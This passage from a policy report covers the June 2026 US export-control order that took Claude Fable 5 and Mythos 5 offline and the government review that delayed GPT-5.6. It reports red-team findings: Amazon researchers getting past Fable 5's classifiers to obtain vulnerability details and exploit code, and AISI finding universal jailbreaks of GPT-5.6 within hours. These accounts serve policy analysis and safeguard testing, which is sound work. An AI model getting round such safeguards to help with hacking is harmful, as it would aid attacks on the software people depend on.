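Finally, the companies could update the cars after selling or deploying them, and could restrict where the cars went while engineers worked on a proper fix. Waymo's software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA recorded that every affected vehicle had received the remedy by 20 April 2026. Remote updates can also spread a fault just as quickly, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

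## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, because the government had no permit it could suspend. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide within five hours of receiving the department's letter. The controls lasted 18 days. When Fable 5 returned, it blocked more requests than before, and Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models.

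| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small group of approved organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon told officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards | The public | The same group |
| 12 June | Commerce sent its letter and Anthropic shut down both models | No customers | No customers |
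| 26 June | Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5 | No customers | Selected US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public | Approved organisations, with talks continuing about adding more |

### The three days before the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safety classifiers that screened users' requests. If a request appeared to involve hacking or dangerous biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

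A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Reuters also cited a source close to the company, who said the government had approved the launch.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's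 frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, quotes an official who said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Later accounts place this attempt after the launch on 9 June, though the official's statement could suggest an earlier objection. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes about a day of talks in which senior officials, including Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

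Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without saying what the threat was. Anthropic kept the models running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's reply that the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. The two accounts are largely consistent. Anthropic would not withdraw a product over a problem it considered small, and officials concluded that it was not taking them seriously.

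Ireland's regulator had also turned to a legal power after X refused an informal request in 2024, but unlike Lutnick, who only had to send a letter, it had to persuade a judge.

### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere. In export law, the term covers organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule therefore covered a British engineer in London or on a temporary visa in California, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

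The order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. OpenAI had answered Italy's order in 2023 by blocking connections from Italy. A similar block on connections from abroad would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

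Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, but could not tell from this who worked at them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, on how heavily technology and security companies rely on staff who are not US citizens.

The letter let Anthropic apply for licences. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, each application had to be for an "individually-validated license". A company could plausibly apply for such licences for a list of hospitals and banks, but hardly for a product it had released to hundreds of millions of people.

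The Dutch court order against Grok had created a similar problem for xAI in March. Each order named a group whose members the company could not identify, so full compliance affected all users. The shutdown of Fable 5 was complete because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. There were no downloaded copies like those that kept DeepSeek's models in use.

Anthropic left its other Claude models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it and other users lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

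### The letter's legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. BIS normally sets licence requirements through published rules that apply to all exporters. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect.

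BIS has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often follows. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore says this type of letter is not new, but calls the breadth of this one "unprecedented". The letter named no suspect buyer and applied to every foreign national in the world.

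The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers exports that might serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

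Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Section 744.22 addresses that kind of risk, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese, which is why Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section odd. The letter did not explain what military intelligence work the models would make possible.

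Commerce could defend the order's breadth as a precaution, since a Chinese officer could sign up as a Canadian. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, which was the point in dispute.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for an engineer who could study a secret design in California and rebuild it in their home country. According to Harvard Law Review, Congress appears to have accepted the rule. It is less clear whether someone who types a question into a chatbot has received any technology.

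### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The model's weights are the part of Fable 5 most likely to count as controlled technology, but users never receive the weights, the design or the source code. They send prompts and get answers. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

BIS's own past statements support that view. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS also classified cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's machines, as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely.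 Its passage suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

If this argument is right, the order was justified only in covering the foreign employees who handled the weights directly. Those employees may have included some of the people Anthropic needed to improve the safeguards.

The best reply is that other developers can use a model's answers to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire much of the original's skill even though the original's weights never leave the company. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this with Claude, so it would struggle to argue that a model's answers don't transfer its abilities.

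Harvard Law Review argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that a chatbot's answers should not count as a release merely because a rival might distil them. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code.

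This reading of the rules is persuasive, though a government lawyer could say that the people who wrote them never imagined a product whose outputs could be used to train imitators. The risk of distillation would also justify a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent, because distillation takes a very large number of queries. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract gets almost nothing that would help copy the model. A limit on bulk use by unverified customers would have addressed the risk more directly.

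Under another theory Rozenshtein raises, some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks, and an answer explaining how to build such a tool might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not mention any type of answer.

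Commerce could also have added advanced models to its general list of controlled items. The Biden administration had written a rule that did this for some model weights, but Trump's BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, saying it would have held back American innovation.

Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also have violated the constitutional protection of free speech. No court has decided whether the letter was lawful.

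### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It said losing Fable 5 had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because a company that falls behind in AI cannot make up the lost time.

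Legion asked the court to set aside the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from certain controls.

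Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access had returned. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of its lawyers in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* as saying that companies building on American AI still face the same threat of arbitrary disruption. Her client had a stake in the issue, but the dismissal did leave the government free to use the same theory again.

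Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. Among other things, the members wanted to know:

- what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use
- whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard
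- whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first
- who could restore access, and on what criteria
- whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

Commerce appears not to have published a reply. The closest thing to an answer came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and said that an "is informed" letter did not need one, unlike ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That answers only part of the members' last question, because it does not explain why the department could skip public notice.

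Kessler also denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He did not describe CAISI's findings.

### The security concern and the weaker models

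The government had good reason to worry about Mythos. When Anthropic first shared the original Mythos model with a limited group in April, it said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider release. Fable 5 made a model of that class available to the public, with safeguards as the main protection against ordinary users using its hacking abilities. Sacks argued that any bypass of those safeguards that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

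Anthropic responded by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit, and the eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model. If this is right, a hostile intelligence service could have got the same help without Fable 5, in one case from a Chinese company that no US licence rule would stop.

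Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. In an open letter, security and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg Government more than 100.

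The comparison shows that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous by the standards of mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have taken the same bypass further. Anthropic responded to that concern by saying that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that the bypass had reached only into this margin. The company distinguishes such minor cases from narrow bypasses, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and from "universal" ones, which unlock a whole class. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

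An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out these models. The official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that these models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This argument depends on what the model could do without its safeguards, so Anthropic's comparison does not rebut it. But the same argument would have applied on 9 June, when the government knew about the launch and, by Anthropic's account, did not object.

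### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington and met officials almost daily. The officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By 16 June the talks had stalled.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, helped lead the negotiations, while Amodei kept a low profile. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

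Fable 5 stayed offline for the time being. The government allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return first because the government knew who would use it. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in April, when it gave a few chosen organisations access to Mythos before any version was available to the public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they "now" presented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying that a licence was no longer required, even for deemed exports. But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations should get Mythos 5.

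### What changed in Fable 5

Anthropic trained an improved classifier for the reported bypass and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9%. Neither figure measures how well Fable 5 resists other techniques.

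The order concerned foreign nationals, but the resulting change to Fable 5 also affects Americans. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead. Some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards stopped them from doing ordinary defensive work.

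Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covered the old safeguards, the department's own specialists thought better of Fable 5's defences than its letter of 12 June implied. But this is Anthropic's description, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the order.

The order clearly caused the shutdown. Its role in the classifier change is slightly less certain, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass and Anthropic might have fixed it anyway. But Anthropic considered the bypass minor and had little commercial reason to annoy programmers with more blocked requests. Without the order, it probably would not have made the change so quickly or accepted as many false alarms.

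It is less clear how much of the change survives in later versions of Fable. Anthropic said in June that it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, so it did not intend the 1 July version to be permanent. The company appears not to have said whether its later models use the same classifier, block the same technique at the same rate or still refuse as many harmless requests. Anthropic had introduced another restriction at launch, the 30-day retention of Fable users' data to help detect misuse, so that one did not result from the order.

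### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson, writing in The New York Times, describe the same terms. Anthropic's announcement gives more detail:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
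- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and described its commitments as partly an extension of that work. A presidential order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary system of early access. The clearest new elements were the sharing of information about safeguards and the promise of staff and computing power.

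Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A scale like this might have given both sides a common basis for discussion on 12 June, when they had no shared definition of a serious bypass.

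The commitments are harder to enforce than X's undertaking to the Irish High Court, but Anthropic has a stronger reason to keep them. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is complying.

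By September, Lutnick was satisfied with the company. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), adding that it was "back on the right side".

### Whether the motive was political

Many people suspected that the order was a punishment, and the phrase "back on the right side" could refer to loyalty as well as security. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind that decision as "slim". Sacks had earlier called the company "woke". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable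 hacking abilities.

Officials, including Sacks, denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes, and Sacks wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports an official's view that the company's handling of the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust.

These denials are weak evidence on their own, but several facts support them. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had much to lose from a shutdown. Amazon took it to Bessent, whom one source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes as more reasonable than Hegseth. Officials tried persuasion before issuing the order, and they lifted it within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. That month, the administration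 also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

An older security dispute concerned access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off the company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the episode damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning strengthened a case that some officials were already making.

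According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass. The suspicion would help explain the letter's focus on military intelligence, but the report relies on one unnamed source.

Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, was unsure of the government's motive, according to Steptoe. On the available evidence, revenge is a poor explanation for the order, but bad relations may well explain how the government handled it. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it the weekend to examine Amazon's report instead of 90 minutes. The department has not published the risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned, which could show how much security concerns influenced the decision.

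## GPT-5.6 and the US review of new models

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and released it to the public on 9 July 2026, 13 days later than planned. No authority ordered the delay. President Trump had announced a voluntary review system for such models on 2 June, but officials had not finished designing it.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

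US agencies already tested new models under agreements with developers. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

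Executive Order 14409 gave the intelligence agencies a role and set out a procedure. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that works as follows:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides this with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking abilities.
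3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the release to partners. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, describes them as 30 days before public release, a common simplification. Under the order's wording, the public could wait 30 days plus the length of the partner stage, which the order does not limit. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

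The benchmark measures only hacking abilities, so a model would not be covered just because it was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, existing or new, so the clause largely restates the law. The clause protects companies less than it seems to, because the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt officials were imposing a licence in practice could not sue under the clause.

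The large developers welcomed the order. ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it "gets the balance right".

### The request and the limited preview

On 25 June, news broke that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The day before, Altman had discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

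OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. The company says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The preview covered Sol, the most capable model; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the cheapest. The public had to wait for all three, although Sol was the only one whose hacking abilities OpenAI compared directly with those of Mythos.

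Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners and cites a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the process more mildly, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI cooperated but objected publicly. It said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Altman began a post on X with "Bad news" and said the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

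CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would make all three models available to everyone on 9 July.

### How voluntary the delay was

Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

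The official was right about the law, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching on 26 June and the president's own order disclaims any permit requirement. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving individual customers, or with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to approve the model.

OpenAI also had reason to expect trouble if it refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined an informal request to withdraw Fable 5, and Lutnick's letter arrived the same afternoon. Fable 5 was still unavailable the day OpenAI started its preview. OpenAI wrote that a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected an open launch to lead to a longer interruption. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the order against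 Anthropic "an implicit threat" to every later model.

No source reports that anyone explicitly threatened OpenAI, and it did not cooperate only out of fear. It had been showing officials the model since before Anthropic's shutdown. Altman also said on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. But OpenAI still planned an open launch after those early talks, so they alone had not persuaded it to wait.

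The delay therefore counts as a response to an informal request, like Meta's training pause in Europe, but there is better evidence of its cause. Altman said publicly what OpenAI had planned and who had asked it to change the plan. The White House denied approving the release but did not deny making the request. OpenAI was only as free to refuse as X and Anthropic had been, and in each of their cases an authority then used its legal powers against the company.

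### What changed besides the date

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the preview and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) at the public launch. A system card is a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Comparing the two cards gives some idea of what happened in between.

| | Preview, 26 June | Public launch, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
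| Share of high-risk hacking cases that the monitoring system caught in OpenAI's tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Outside tests of the safeguards | Mentioned briefly | Described, with fixes by OpenAI |
| Special access for security professionals | Identity check | Identity check, stronger account security and new limits on high-risk organisations and countries |

OpenAI probably did not retrain the models. Sol's scores on tests of medical knowledge and of refusing dangerous biology requests are identical in the two cards, although the company may have copied the June figures without rerunning the tests. The monitoring system's results also barely changed.

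The July card says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that OpenAI had chosen to start conservatively. Because this comparison is with earlier models, not the June preview, it doesn't show that the review changed the safeguards. OpenAI had already warned in June that the safeguards might block legitimate work.

Outside testers did prompt some changes. Starting on 3 June, four private organisations spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch. The testing began before the government's request, but an open launch on 26 June would have left about two weeks less for fixes.

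Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the safeguards. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which work across many kinds of request, and it often developed them within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike real attackers, AISI could see the monitoring system's reasoning and its classification of each message.

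The July card's chapter on safeguards credits these fixes to the private testers and AISI, not to US reviewers. CAISI may have found problems that OpenAI fixed without saying so there.

The new limits on high-risk organisations and countries are the change most likely to have come from the US government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that US officials feared misuse by foreign militaries and intelligence services, which was also the stated reason for the order against Anthropic. OpenAI has not said that the government asked for the limits. The review delayed the launch and gave OpenAI more time to fix its safeguards, but there is no public evidence that US testers caused any particular fix.

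### Control over who gets the strongest models

In July the government's role appeared to grow. CNBC reported that the government would now have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the CNBC report, which relied on two unnamed sources. One source said the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official again responded that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve AI releases.

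The government had already approved a list of organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic then added to that list. The Next Web's statement that the companies had made these choices themselves until then is therefore not quite right for Anthropic. If CNBC's sources are right, the change was that a company could no longer add partners on its own.

Executive Order 14409 refers only to companies collaborating with the government to select partners. But if officials could veto companies' choices, the effect on availability could last longer than the GPT-5.6 delay. Everyone who wanted GPT-5.6 could use it after 13 days, whereas a hospital or foreign bank that officials leave off the list of partners may never get the version of a model with fewer safeguards.

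### The unpublished framework

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline. Two days later, the White House announced that the framework was finished, but did not publish it or say which tests it would use or when companies would start following it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the few companies that have seen the review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and most developers of open models were left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the document. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models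 it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners matters for Britain, whose AISI had found the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The order gives the US government access to a model before "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as a partner, it might have to wait up to 30 days while US agencies test the model first. If it doesn't, it is unclear when AISI could begin testing. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

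### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2

It is not publicly known whether US reviewers delayed or changed any later frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had promised in June to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier, so officials probably saw Fable 5.2 before its release, but that does not show that they changed the model or its launch date. GPT-5.6 remains the clearest case of a US review delaying a release.

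Later delays would be harder to see. The public learned about this one because OpenAI already had a launch planned and Altman complained when it changed. A company that expects a 30-day review can hand over its model a month early and announce a launch date only afterwards. The review might delay the release by a month without anyone reporting it, or cause no delay if the company needed that month for its own tests.

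### The case for informal review

Informal review is fast. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than two weeks, whereas European privacy investigations can take more than a year. Congress had not passed a law for frontier models, and several more generations of models might come out before it did.

The US review also gives companies access to knowledge they lack. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign governments are looking for but can't publish that information. A secret benchmark is also harder to cheat. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that developers might try to "game" regulators' tests. Early access then lets trusted partners repair their systems before attackers can use the model.

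The delay to GPT-5.6 also did much less damage than the interruption of similar length to Fable 5, because it came before anyone outside the preview had built anything on the model. Fable 5's customers lost a product they had begun to depend on, and one of them sued.

The James Madison Institute argues that voluntary testing by CAISI can achieve the government's aims without coercive powers that officials might use to demand political concessions. That is a good argument for the arrangement before June, but it applies less well to a request made after an order against a competitor.

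### The case against

Companies do not know what standard they have to meet. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based" in a comment to Politico relayed by PYMNTS. The treatment of the two companies supports his view. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, although nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. They raised no public objection to the launch of GPT-5.6, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of testing. The testing conditions may have differed too much for a direct comparison, and officials may have had secret reasons for treating the models differently. Because the government has not published its criteria, nobody outside it can check whether the difference in treatment was justified.

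A company that gets an unfavourable answer also has nothing to appeal. A court can review an order, even a secret one, but OpenAI received only a request. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, reaches much the same conclusion.

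The secrecy leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election, or holding back a company's model while a rival he has invested in goes ahead. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened, but the large developers have a documented advantage because they have read rules that smaller competitors have not.

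Some critics object to the delay. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that the United States was abandoning the strategy it needed to win the AI race. In July a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. A 13-day wait is unlikely to decide the race, but repeated 30-day reviews could matter more, particularly if foreign developers release models of similar strength in the meantime.

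The arguments for secrecy justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the scores, but not who decides, how long a review can last, what happens when a model fails or how a company can contest the result. The government could publish those details without helping an attacker. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review.

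## Court orders in the United States

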